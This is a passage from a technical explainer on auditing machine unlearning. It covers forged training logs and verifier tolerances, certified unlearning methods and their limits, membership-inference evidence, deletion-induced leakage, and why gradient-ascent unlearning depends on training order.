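$$\text{matching error} = \frac{\eta}{b}\,\lVert g - g' \rVert$$

With the learning rate of 0.01 that both groups used, this formula gives the largest difference between the two gradients that LeNet's reproduction error could mask. The second row assumes that the error stays at $10^{-8}$ for larger batches, which was roughly true.

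| Numbers and hardware | Batch size | Reproduction error | Largest difference that hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, same GPU | 100 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, same GPU | 2,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.002 |
| 32-bit, different GPU, deterministic | 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
| bfloat16 | 100 | $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.66 |

When Suliman and colleagues used 32-bit numbers and replaced one example in 2,000, the matching error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error, depending on the example and the stage of training. Forging came closest to succeeding when they used bfloat16 and replaced one example in 100. The matching error was then either about the same size as the reproduction error or ten times larger.

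They traced the variation to the model's loss on the deleted example. Once the model classifies a digit confidently, the loss on that digit is low and its gradient is close to zero. Many other digits also have gradients close to zero by then, so swapping one for another barely changes the update. Early in training, the gradients are large and point in different directions, so the search finds no good replacement. The matching error did not correlate with how similar two images looked, as measured by the distance between their pixels.

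However, a training run usually passes through the data many times, and the deleted example appears once in each pass, including the early ones. The owner has to replace every appearance, not just the ones that are easy to forge. The verifier can show that the log is forged by finding a single bad step.

But the verifier has to find that step. MNIST in batches of 1,000 gives 60 steps per pass, so over 20 passes a deleted digit appears in 20 of 1,200 steps. The forged log doesn't show which 20. A verifier who recomputes 50 steps chosen at random has about a 58% chance of including at least one of them, and may include only a late one whose error is small. Reliable detection therefore requires recomputing most of the log, which takes nearly as much computation as training the model.

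### Choosing a tolerance

A verifier who sets the tolerance too low will reject honest owners. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a verifier who recomputes LeNet's steps on one GPU, observes errors of $10^{-8}$ and uses that as the tolerance. An honest owner who trained on a different GPU then fails the check, because the error between the two machines is 10 to 100 times larger. If the verifier raises the tolerance to avoid this, some forged steps that would have failed will pass.

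Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue for accepting no error. The computation is deterministic given the original random seeds, software and hardware, so any discrepancy points to foul play. The zero in the table above supports their argument. Suliman and colleagues agree that such a strict rule may suit high-stakes uses such as medicine, but call it unrealistic as a general requirement because the original hardware is often unavailable by the time someone checks.

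The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden. A regulator that announced the rule in advance could require developers to train in deterministic mode and keep a machine of the same type available, but one that receives a deletion complaint about an existing model has to work with whatever setup the developer used. It also has to confirm what that setup was, because an owner with a forged log would benefit from claiming hardware or number formats that produce larger errors.

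A verifier might also detect a forged log by replaying several recorded steps in a row, without restarting from each checkpoint. According to Dixit and colleagues, Baluta's group showed that small numerical errors can grow during training. A forged log that passes when each step is checked separately might therefore drift noticeably from the recorded weights over several steps. Honest rounding errors also grow, so the verifier would need a separate tolerance for each length of run.

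The drift also depends on the model. Dixit and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and the steps are small enough, later steps do not magnify the gap a substitute creates. Under their conditions, which also limit the mismatch each time the substitute reappears, the final weights differ from the original ones by no more than the size of the first mismatch between gradients. Deep networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so this guarantee does not cover them.

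### When no other batch gives the same step

All the forging methods in these tests leave some error. If a different batch gave exactly the same update, a verifier could not detect the forgery with any error tolerance, because the only remaining error would be the rounding error that also occurs in honest training.

Baluta and colleagues give conditions under which this can't happen at a particular step, and a verifier can check these conditions on the actual checkpoint. Suliman and colleagues report that the methods used in earlier forging papers cannot forge, in this exact sense, the logs that those papers had treated as forgeable.

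Such a guarantee is possible if the examples' gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each average gradient can then come from only one mix of examples. A model can have at most as many independent gradients as it has weights. LeNet has 61,706 weights, only slightly more than the 60,000 images in MNIST, so the images' gradients could all be independent, although someone would have to compute whether they are. In the one-weight model from the previous section, all gradients lie on the same line, which is why two copies of (1,2) could replace (1,3) and (1,1).

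This reasoning covers only substitutes from a known, finite dataset, but an owner might invent new examples. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for batches of one, no other input can give the same gradient in a fully connected network, where every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer.

Their proof starts with the first layer, where each unit has a weight for every input value and a bias, a constant that the network adds. The bias gradient is a list $\delta$ with one number for each unit, and the weight gradient is the input $x$ multiplied by $\delta$. If two examples give the same gradient, they have the same $\delta$ and the same product, so their inputs must also be the same. A similar argument for the last layer shows that the labels must match.

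The proof divides by $\delta$ and assumes without justification that it is nonzero. Many networks use units that switch off completely for some inputs. If two different images with the same label switch off every unit in the first layer, $\delta$ is zero for both and they produce identical updates. This should be rare in a wide layer, but it is an exception to the theorem as stated.

Without a bias (constant term), linear regression gives the examples (3,1) and (1,3) the same gradient at $w = 0$. Dixit and colleagues point out that a bias rules out such coincidences whenever the gradient is nonzero. The gradient for the bias is the prediction error, which is −1 for the first example and −3 for the second.

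Larger batches are different. Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient whenever

$$d\,b > d_1\,(d + b)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each input, $b$ is the batch size and $d_1$ is the number of units in the first layer. The left side counts the values that a forger could alter, one for each pixel of each image. The right side counts the equations that the alterations must satisfy. There are $d_1 b$ equations to keep every first-layer unit's response to every image the same, and $d_1 d$ to keep the gradient of every first-layer weight the same. If all of them hold and the labels stay put, nothing further along in the network changes either. A system of this kind with more unknowns than equations always has infinitely many solutions.

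An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a batch of 32 has 25,088 values to alter. The condition holds easily with 8 units in the first layer, which give 6,528 equations, but fails with 128 units, which give 104,448.

Substitutes may exist even when the condition fails, because the proof considers only changes that leave the labels and all the first-layer responses unchanged, and some of its equations are redundant. An exact count gives at least $(d-d_1)(b-d_1)$ independent ways to alter the batch whenever $d$ and $b$ are both larger than $d_1$, so with 128 units, a batch of 129 images is enough. Large batches help the forger here too, but for a different reason than in the averaging theorem.

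The requirement that training images be real images protects the verifier. Each stored pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255, but the equations don't enforce this. Suliman and colleagues produced a substitute for 32 MNIST digits in a network with 8 first-layer units, with a matching error of only about $10^{-7}$. But their method can't guarantee that the altered pixels are values an image file could hold, and a verifier can reject a batch that contains any other value. They know of no efficient way to find valid substitutes and conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible.

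They also searched exhaustively for exact substitutes using images of four pixels, each with two to six possible values. They found none in the searches they completed, the largest of which covered about 7.6 million batches. This is weak evidence about realistic networks. One of the two models they tested had ten hidden units and only four input pixels, so the theorem gives no reason to expect substitutes for that model at any batch size, even if pixels could take any value.

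For now, therefore, real examples don't match a training step closely enough for forgers to use, and the batches that do match may include data that isn't real.

### How rare close substitutes are

Dixit and colleagues ask how much room there is for substitutes that match approximately. They treat each data point as a position in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each value in the point, and bound the volume of the region in which a point could replace the original at a single step:

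$$\text{volume} \le C \cdot (\text{matching error})^{(d-r)/2}$$

The matching error is measured on the gradients, before the learning rate scales it down. The number $r$ describes how insensitive the gradient is to the data. At any point, changing the data in some directions affects the gradient at a rate below a chosen cutoff. The theorem defines $r$ as the largest number of such directions at any point in the region under study, and assumes that $r$ is smaller than $d$.

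The exponent comes from cutting the region into balls whose radius is proportional to the square root of the error. Within each ball, substitutes can spread across the full width in the $r$ insensitive directions, but must stay within a distance proportional to the error in the other $d-r$ directions. They therefore fill a volume proportional to the error raised to the power $r/2 + (d-r)$. The number of balls grows as the error to the power $-d/2$, so multiplying the two gives a total volume proportional to the error to the power $(d-r)/2$.

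If $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, the exponent is 4, so a tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound 10,000-fold. If $r = 9$, the same change shrinks it only about threefold. If a model has fewer weights than the data has dimensions, it can't respond to every direction of change in the data, which raises $r$ and weakens the bound.

The constant $C$ grows very quickly with $d$, which limits what can be concluded about real data from the result. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that at a fixed tolerance the bound increases without limit as data points get larger. For example, suppose that images have 784 pixels, $r$ is 0, and the cutoff and the constant that limits how fast the sensitivity varies are both 1. The bound is then smaller than the volume of the whole region only if the gradients match to within about 0.000075.

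For batches of one and a learning rate of 0.01, a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ on the weights allows the gradients to differ by $10^{-6}$, and the bound is extremely small. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ allows a difference of $10^{-4}$, which makes the bound larger than the region itself and therefore uninformative. Whether the theorem is useful can thus depend on whether the verifier has the right GPU. Replacing one example in a batch of $b$ has the same effect on the bound as making the error $b$ times larger, so the bound becomes less informative as batches grow.

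Dixit and colleagues convert volumes into probabilities by assuming that the data follow a smooth distribution with few extreme values. Under this assumption, a random draw almost never yields a close substitute when the error is small enough. They infer that a forger would have to use highly atypical data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests on the batches.

That inference applies when the owner invents examples. Thudi and colleagues instead searched among ordinary digits from the dataset, which no test for odd-looking data would flag. When an owner uses such digits, the verifier has to rely on the matching error.

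Even a set with a small volume can contain valid substitutes. There are finitely many images with whole-number pixels, so any set of them has zero volume, whether it contains no images or a million. A verifier therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether any valid substitutes exist. Text raises the same difficulty because documents are sequences of discrete symbols.

Exact duplicates break the smoothness assumption altogether. Suppose another website has republished the article about the shopkeeper's bankruptcy word for word, and the request names only the original. The copy has the same gradient at every checkpoint, so the owner can substitute it throughout the log with no matching error on any hardware. This works however small a region the theorem allows, because the two examples are identical. If the training rules forbid repeats, a verifier might still notice that the log uses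 the copy twice in each pass.

Dixit and colleagues analyse one step at a time and leave open what an owner could do over several steps, for example by letting the weights stray and correcting them later.

### Whom the replies help

All these replies assume that the verifier has a log. A verifier who has only the final weights cannot measure the matching error, because that requires recorded checkpoints, so the replies do not help in that case.

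The tests by Suliman and colleagues cover only a narrow case, even for a verifier with a log. The verifier trains the model and records the checkpoints, then challenges the forger to replace the batch at one randomly chosen step, so the checkpoints are genuine. In a real dispute, the owner supplies the log and could alter the checkpoints as well as the data. Other researchers have studied ways to mislead verifiers by doing this, with mixed success. Cryptographic training proofs are designed to rule out this kind of tampering.

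The replies show that for the small models in these tests, with 32-bit numbers and a well-chosen tolerance, the known forging methods would not have fooled a verifier who checked the whole log. They do not refute the theorem that some dataset is forgeable at any positive tolerance.

Thudi and colleagues left language models, the harder case, to future work. Suliman and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with 657,758 weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 32-bit numbers, its reproduction errors were the largest of their four models, at up to about $10^{-6}$. Replacing whole batches still produced matching errors at least 10,000 times larger, and single replacements again worked best when the model's loss on the deleted example was low.

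Results on small models may overstate how well a verifier could detect forgery in commercial language models. Commercial models have billions of weights or more, and their developers typically train them with very large batches and bfloat16. A deletion request usually covers a tiny fraction of any batch. Suliman and colleagues list large batches, low precision and small replaced fractions among the conditions that make forgery easier. They also note that recomputing every step may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

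Rare tokens could help a verifier tell a real training step from an imitation. A language model stores a separate list of numbers for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model uses different lists for reading text and for predicting it, a step of plain SGD changes only the reading lists of tokens that appear in the batch. If a deleted document contained a rare token that appeared nowhere else in its batch, the recorded checkpoint would show a change in that token's reading list that substitute data without the token could not reproduce. Most personal names are less revealing, because models split them into common pieces that thousands of other documents also contain.

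## Certified unlearning: a guarantee about an algorithm's possible outputs

Certified unlearning offers a mathematical proof instead of a log, which can be forged. The proof applies to the whole distribution of models that an unlearning algorithm can produce, but a verifier who receives one set of weights has only a single draw from that distribution.

### The definition

Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data and $F$ the forget set. The unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the trained model $A(D)$, the data and the deletion request. The reference algorithm $R$ uses only the retain set, $D \setminus F$. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, call $U$ an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified unlearning algorithm if, for every forget set $F$ and every set $S$ of possible models,

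$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[R(D \setminus F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] + \delta$$

The set $S$ can be anything a verifier might look for, such as "models that complete the deleted sentence". The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break that limit. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. If 1% of reference models complete the sentence, at most about 2.7% of unlearned models do. The second inequality prevents the opposite failure, a model that is conspicuously bad on the forget set. If half of the reference models answer a question correctly, at least 18% of the unlearned models must too. Retraining achieves $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$.

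The bound also covers anything someone later computes from the weights, including the result of a relearning attack. A valid certificate with a small $\varepsilon$ would therefore limit how much easier it is to recover the knowledge from the unlearned model than from a reference model.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, point out that the definition requires only that some suitable $R$ exists. $R$ can be ordinary retraining, or it can train without the forget set and then run the unlearning algorithm with an empty request, so that both models go through the same final steps. Under the second choice, an algorithm that always returns the same blank model gets a perfect certificate, so the certificate is not evidence that the model still works.

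### From differential privacy to neural networks

The inequalities come from differential privacy, which applies them to a training algorithm run with and without one person's record. If the algorithm satisfies them, the model's owner can fulfill a deletion request without changing the model, because it already comes from nearly the same distribution as a model retrained without that record.

The protection from differentially private training weakens as more records are deleted. A guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for one record becomes $(k\varepsilon,\ k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$ for $k$ records, so an owner who wants $\varepsilon = 1$ for 1,000 deletions must train with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Koloskova and colleagues calculate that the variance of the noise grows at least as fast as $k^2$. They compared differentially private training with their own unlearning method on CIFAR-100, a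 set of small photographs in 100 categories, unlearning only the last layers of a network pretrained on public images. Their method reached 60% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 1$, while differentially private training never exceeded 20%, even with $\varepsilon$ relaxed to 50.

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues applied the definition to removing data from linear models. Their method starts from the trained weights and uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining data to move towards its minimum. In the one-weight model from earlier, training on (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3) gives a weight of 2. Without (1,3), the average loss at 2 has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, so the method subtracts 1/2 and arrives at 1.5, exactly where retraining would end.

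The jump is exact because the loss is quadratic. With other losses, it leaves a small gradient whose direction may leak information about the removed example. Guo and colleagues hide this gradient by adding a random term to the loss during training. Their proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so that retraining has only one solution to reach. Sekhari and colleagues also worked with convex losses in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), and Koloskova and colleagues credit them with helping to establish a theoretical gap between certified unlearning and differential privacy. A neural network's loss has many minima, so two training runs may reach very different weights.

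### Rewinding a neural network

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, avoid the need for a single destination by returning to a point where the two runs had not yet moved far apart. The owner does the following:

1. Train for $T$ steps, using all $n$ examples at every step, and save the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end. Add random noise to the final weights before using them.
2. When a request arrives to delete $m$ examples, load that checkpoint.
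3. Train for $K$ steps on the retain set.
4. Add fresh noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every weight, and use the result.

The checkpoint in step 2 is still influenced by the forget set. To bound that influence, the proof compares the result with a hypothetical retraining run of $T$ steps from the same initial weights. The two runs diverge during the first $T-K$ steps because they use different data. After that they follow the same loss but start from different weights, so the gap can keep growing.

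Mu and Klabjan assume that no example's gradient is ever longer than $G$, and that the loss is smooth, meaning that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. With learning rate $\eta$, the final gap is then at most

$$\Delta = \frac{2mG}{Ln}\left[\left(1+\frac{\eta L n}{n-m}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta L)^{K}$$

and the noise that hides it is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

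The noise turns each endpoint into a distribution over possible models, and the two distributions overlap almost completely if $\sigma$ is large compared with $\Delta$. To see how much noise this requires, let $n$ be 10,000 and $m$ be 100, with $G = L = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$.

| Share of training redone | Noise per weight, 100 steps in all | Noise per weight, 1,000 steps in all |
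|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 1,300 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that an owner can get a certificate without any retraining by adding enough noise to the old weights. For the short training run, redoing half of the training considerably reduces the noise required. For the long training run, the gap bound grows so fast that only full retraining gives a usable model. Real gaps are probably much smaller than this worst case, but an owner who adds less noise than the bound requires no longer has the proof.

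The published experiments do not fully meet the assumptions. Mu and Klabjan trained on large mini-batches, not on all the data at once, and estimated $L$ and $G$ by sampling. In their main comparisons, they set the noise to 0.01 for every certified method.

Koloskova and colleagues dispense with smoothness. They first shrink the weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most $C_0$. At each of $T$ steps, they compute a gradient on retained data, cut its length to at most $C_1$, take the step and add noise. Two models that start within the limit are at most $2C_0$ apart, and one step can widen the gap by at most $2\eta C_1$, whatever the loss looks like. In the simplest version, the required variance of the noise at each step is

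$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,(C_0 + C_1\eta T)^2$$

After the noisy steps, the owner can fine-tune on the retain set without noise, since this doesn't use the forget set again. In tests with $\varepsilon = 1$ on a network of about 20,000 weights, the method took 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while retraining took 30.

In one of these runs, the noisy steps cut accuracy almost to zero and fine-tuning quickly restored it. Koloskova and colleagues infer that useful information survived the noisy steps, but their own theorem limits how much could have survived. The proof uses only the length limit $C_0$, so it covers any two starting models, including an untrained one. If success within 23 passes is nearly certain from the trained model, it must have at least a 37% chance from an untrained model put through the same noisy steps. They compared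 their method with ordinary retraining and with adding noise once, but not with fine-tuning an untrained model after the same noisy steps.

They also acknowledge that their method is hard to scale. Adding noise of a fixed size to every weight produces a noise vector whose length is proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so the vector is about 220 times longer for a network of a billion weights than for one of 20,000.

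### What one set of weights can show

Suppose a model has one weight. Retraining draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unlearning algorithm draws it from one with mean 0.1 and the same standard deviation. This algorithm satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.00005$. The owner publishes a weight of 0.3. Its likelihood under unlearning, divided by its likelihood under retraining, is

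$$\frac{e^{-(0.3-0.1)^2/2}}{e^{-0.3^2/2}} = e^{0.025} \approx 1.025$$

Unlearning and retraining are almost equally likely to produce a weight of 0.3, as the certificate guarantees. But an owner could also get 0.3 by training on the forget set, then ignore the deletion request and publish that weight. The certificate doesn't cover this case, because it compares unlearning with retraining and the owner did neither.

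An unusual weight wouldn't settle the matter either. At 3.5 the ratio is 1.41, above the limit of $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, yet an honest run can produce that weight. The allowance $\delta$ exists for such cases. A verifier who could run the unlearning algorithm 1,000 times could estimate its mean to within about 0.03, which is enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0. Sarmasarkar and colleagues similarly use repeated runs to compute lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, but a verifier can't do this with the final weights alone.

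The guarantee also depends on randomness that the verifier does not see. Sarmasarkar and colleagues show that it can hold against an adversary who knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not against one who knows the noise. With rewind-to-delete, anyone who knew the noise could subtract it and recover the exact weights from step 3, which the certificate does not cover.

Because the noise is secret, a dishonest owner can keep the old weights and claim that noise accounts for the difference between them and the weights that honest unlearning would have produced. A verifier could test whether that difference looks like a random draw, but only after recomputing the honest result, which requires the checkpoint and the retain set. An auditor would therefore need to confirm both that the owner ran $U$ and that the owner drew the noise fairly.

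### The same problem for accusers

People who accuse a developer of training on their data have the reverse problem, because they must rule out that the weights came from a run that never used that data. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't do this unless the accuser knows the test's false-positive rate, which is the share of models trained without the data that the test would wrongly flag.

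Accusers usually estimate this rate by applying the test to other documents that the model is known not to have seen. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose that half of the models trained without a certain document have a loss of 0 on it and the rest have a loss of 1, while every other unseen document always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other documents, so its estimated false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate is 50%. The estimate is wrong because it comes from testing many documents on one model, while the true rate depends on how the result varies across models.

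Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives doesn't solve the problem. If J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne", a model that never trained on the novels would still assign the published version a higher probability than one about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned Harry Potter's name from reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites.

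An accuser can get a valid false-positive rate by adding random data to a text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in an article's web page and later ranks all possible nine-digit numbers by the model's loss on them. If the model was trained without the number or anything influenced by it, the hidden number has at most a 1% chance of ranking among the lowest 1% of losses. The newspaper can calculate this without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks, which spread a random signal through a text, and the extraction of long verbatim passages.

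The hidden number could help expose a false claim of deletion. If the newspaper asks for the article's removal and the number's loss still ranks in the lowest 1% afterward, the article or a copy of it probably still influences the model. But an ordinary rank would not prove removal, because the owner may have trained the model to give that number a higher loss.

### When retraining reveals the deleted data

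Certified methods usually treat retraining as the ideal. Chourasia and Shah (2022) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that even perfect retraining can expose a deleted record when people decide whether to request deletion after seeing what a published model reveals.

In their example, each record is one of the numbers −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the model is the sum of the records. The database contains −2, 2 and either −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

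| Original records | First sum | Records left | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

An observer who knows how people react can infer from the second sum alone whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. The owner deleted the record and recomputed everything correctly, but it had already influenced who else left. In a realistic version, a published model exposes one member of a minority group, many other members then withdraw their data, and the group's reduced presence in the next model reveals the first person's affiliation.

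*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta et al., 2021) requires an unlearning algorithm's outputs to be nearly indistinguishable from those of retraining, even when deletion requests depend on published models. Chourasia and Shah prove that this is not enough, because for some algorithms that imitate retraining perfectly, an observer can use a single later release to identify a record deleted at the tenth request with at least 99% probability.

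They also object to algorithms that keep hidden intermediate results. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, they prove that an algorithm can satisfy the usual definition at every release and still reveal a deleted record to someone who sees enough releases. Rewind-to-delete looks open to this criticism. Its checkpoint comes from training on the deleted data, and the owner may reuse that checkpoint for the next request. Each release gets fresh noise, so averaging several releases would cancel some of the noise.

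Chourasia and Shah propose forbidding such hidden state and replacing retraining as the standard. Under their standard, the updated model must be hard to distinguish from some random output that does not depend on the deleted record. They prove that when requests can depend on published models, the owner must also protect the records still in the database, because otherwise those models can influence other people's requests. Their method continues training the current model on the remaining data and adds noise at every step. The noise protects the remaining records and gradually erases the influence of deleted ones. Their proofs require a smooth loss that is either convex or bounded.

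This criticism concerns what an observer can infer, not whether the owner used the data. In the sums example, the history claim is true because the second sum used only the remaining records. A regulator who cares about processing might accept that claim, even though the person whose record leaked might not.

### When one person's deletion exposes another

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) considers the people who did not ask for their data to be deleted. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of salaries is even. The median is 40 thousand. If the person earning 60 thousand has their record deleted, an exact recomputation gives 30 thousand, which is a colleague's salary.

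The median reveals someone's salary even before any deletion, so the leak may come from the choice of statistic. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct statistics that an owner can publish once with strong privacy, but that leak when the owner keeps recomputing them after deletions. In one example, each record is a number from 1 to $n$, and the statistic is how many of these numbers have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the statistic by at most 1, so a little noise hides that record's effect.

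Suppose that other people's records contain a random half of the numbers, once each, and that an attacker controls another $3n$ copies of every number. The attacker chooses some numbers and requests the deletion of two copies of each. The attacker's remaining copies of a chosen number leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, which becomes 2 only if someone else's record contains that number. The attacker can therefore use the new statistic to estimate how many of the chosen numbers appear in other people's records. Deleting a third copy of each restores the original remainders, so the attacker can repeat the process with a different selection. After $n$ rounds, the attacker can reconstruct almost all the other records, unless the error in each estimate is at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}$.

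This attack requires about $3n^2$ records, but for a modified task, the number required can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The result applies to every definition that perfect retraining satisfies. It does not show that ordinary neural networks leak this way, because the tasks were built for the proof.

The person whose data is deleted is also at risk if an observer can compare the models from before and after the deletion. If a sum is published both times, subtracting one from the other reveals the deleted value exactly. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions of data deleted from linear regression models. Mu and Klabjan tested an attack that compares the two models when the second is fully retrained without noise. On photographs of celebrities it scored 0.81, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. On hospital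 records it did barely better than guessing. Chourasia and Shah exclude such comparisons because they hold that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. Cohen and colleagues think people may knowingly accept this risk for themselves but may not impose a similar one on others.

They also find a gap in Chourasia and Shah's definition, which applies to each release separately. An algorithm could publish a random string of bits and then, after a deletion, publish the same string with each bit flipped where the deleted record has a 1. Each string alone reveals nothing about the record, but anyone who compares the two can recover it.

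Their own definition considers the whole sequence of releases. Someone who knows only the first release and the deleted records must be able to simulate all the later releases, so those reveal nothing more about the people who stayed. An owner can meet this standard for a sum by publishing it once with noise and then subtracting each deleted value from the published figure. The error does not grow with the number of deletions, but it would if the owner also had to protect the people who left.

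An owner can meet the definition even more easily by publishing a result once and ignoring every deletion request, since the later releases then contain nothing new. Cohen and colleagues give this as a valid example for the median. Their definition protects the people who stay, but it doesn't assure people who asked to leave that the owner deleted anything.

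## Why forget-set gradients alone cannot reproduce retraining

The common unlearning methods for language models come with no certificate. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran one of them, but that helps only if the method can produce what retraining would have produced. Yu and colleagues argue that a large family of these methods can't guarantee this unless they account for the order in which the model learned its data.

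Yu and colleagues call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local in their basic forms. Local methods are fast because their running time depends on the size of the forget set, not on the billions of words in the rest of the data. But developers now train language models in stages, such as instruction following, then mathematics, then refusing dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues take two models trained on the same datasets in different orders, apply the same local method to both, and show that the resulting models diverge. If both should behave like the same retrained model, the method fails on at least one of them.

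### Two orders and one target

Suppose a model has two weights and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The retain set is one example with input (1,1) and label 1.8, and the forget set is one example with input (1,0) and label 3. Training starts from weights (0,0). Each stage trains on one of these examples, minimising the squared error on it plus the squared distance from the weights at the start of that stage.

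Training on the retain set alone gives (0.6, 0.6), the retrained target. Training on the retain set and then the forget set gives (1.8, 0.6), and the reverse order gives (1.6, 0.1). Both models have the same target because removing the forget stage from either history leaves the same training run.

The developer runs gradient ascent on the forget example with a step size of 0.05. Each step multiplies the error $w_1 - 3$ by 1.1 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the second input value is zero.

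| Ascent steps | Forget set learned last | Forget set learned first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.80, 0.60) | (1.60, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.50) |
| 7 | (0.66, 0.60) | (0.27, 0.10) | (0.39, 0.50) |
| 30 | (−17.94, 0.60) | (−21.43, 0.10) | (3.49, 0.50) |

The model that learned the forget set last passes very close to the target after seven steps, but the developer can't tell from the forget set to stop there. The other model can never reach the target because ascent on the forget example can't correct its second weight. That weight is wrong because the forget example influenced how the model later fitted the retained example.

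### The theorem and its proof

Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear models trained in two stages, A and B, with the same kind of penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. Let $v_t$ be the difference between the weights of the two models, one trained in each order, after $t$ steps of ascent on the forget set. Write the $k$ forget inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, with labels $y$. One ascent step on the average squared error is

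$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(Xw_t - y)$$

Both models take this step with the same $X$ and $y$. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the labels and leaves

$$v_t = (I+M)^t\,v_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X$$

In the example, $M$ has 0.1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which gives $0.2 \times 1.1^{30} \approx 3.49$ for the first weight and 0.5 for the second.

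The vector $v_0$ is the sum of $Pv_0$, which lies in the span of the forget inputs, and a part orthogonal to all of them. $M$ maps the orthogonal part to zero, so that part never changes. Within the span, $M$ scales each of its eigenvectors by a positive factor $\lambda_j$, so the difference along that eigenvector grows as $(1+\lambda_j)^t$. If $\bar\lambda$ is the average of these factors, weighted by how much of $Pv_0$ lies along each eigenvector, then by convexity the length of the part in the span grows to at least $(1+\bar\lambda)^t$ times its original value.

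Weights matter only through predictions, so the theorem measures the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs. Once the growing part is large enough to outweigh the constant part, this difference is at least

$$\frac{s^2\,\lVert Pv_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\bar\lambda)^{2t}$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to changes within the span of the forget inputs. If the data come from continuous distributions and there are at least $k$ test inputs, $s$ and $Pv_0$ are nonzero with probability one. The two orders therefore almost always lead to models that ascent drives apart exponentially.

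The impossibility follows from the triangle inequality. If two models are each within an average squared distance $c$ of the same retrained model, they are within $4c$ of each other. So if their predictions differ by more than $4c$, at most one of them can meet the standard.

### How much of this depends on the linear model

The argument assumes a single target, but when stages A and B both contain retained data, retraining in each order would give two different models. The theorem still holds for long runs, because the distance between the two retrained models is fixed while the distance between the unlearned ones keeps growing. It is less conclusive when a developer stops early, because retraining might also have left some of the remaining difference.

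The exponential rate comes from the squared loss, whose gradient grows with the error. Language models use a loss based on the logarithm of a probability, and its gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is bounded. Suppose two one-weight models give the forget answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$, with $w = 3$ in the first (a probability of 95%) and $w = 2$ in the second (88%). Under gradient ascent with small steps, $w + e^w$ falls at a constant rate, so the gap between the two weights widens from 1 but levels off at about 13.7. The models still behave very differently along the way, since the first takes about 2.6 times as many steps as the second to fall to 50%.

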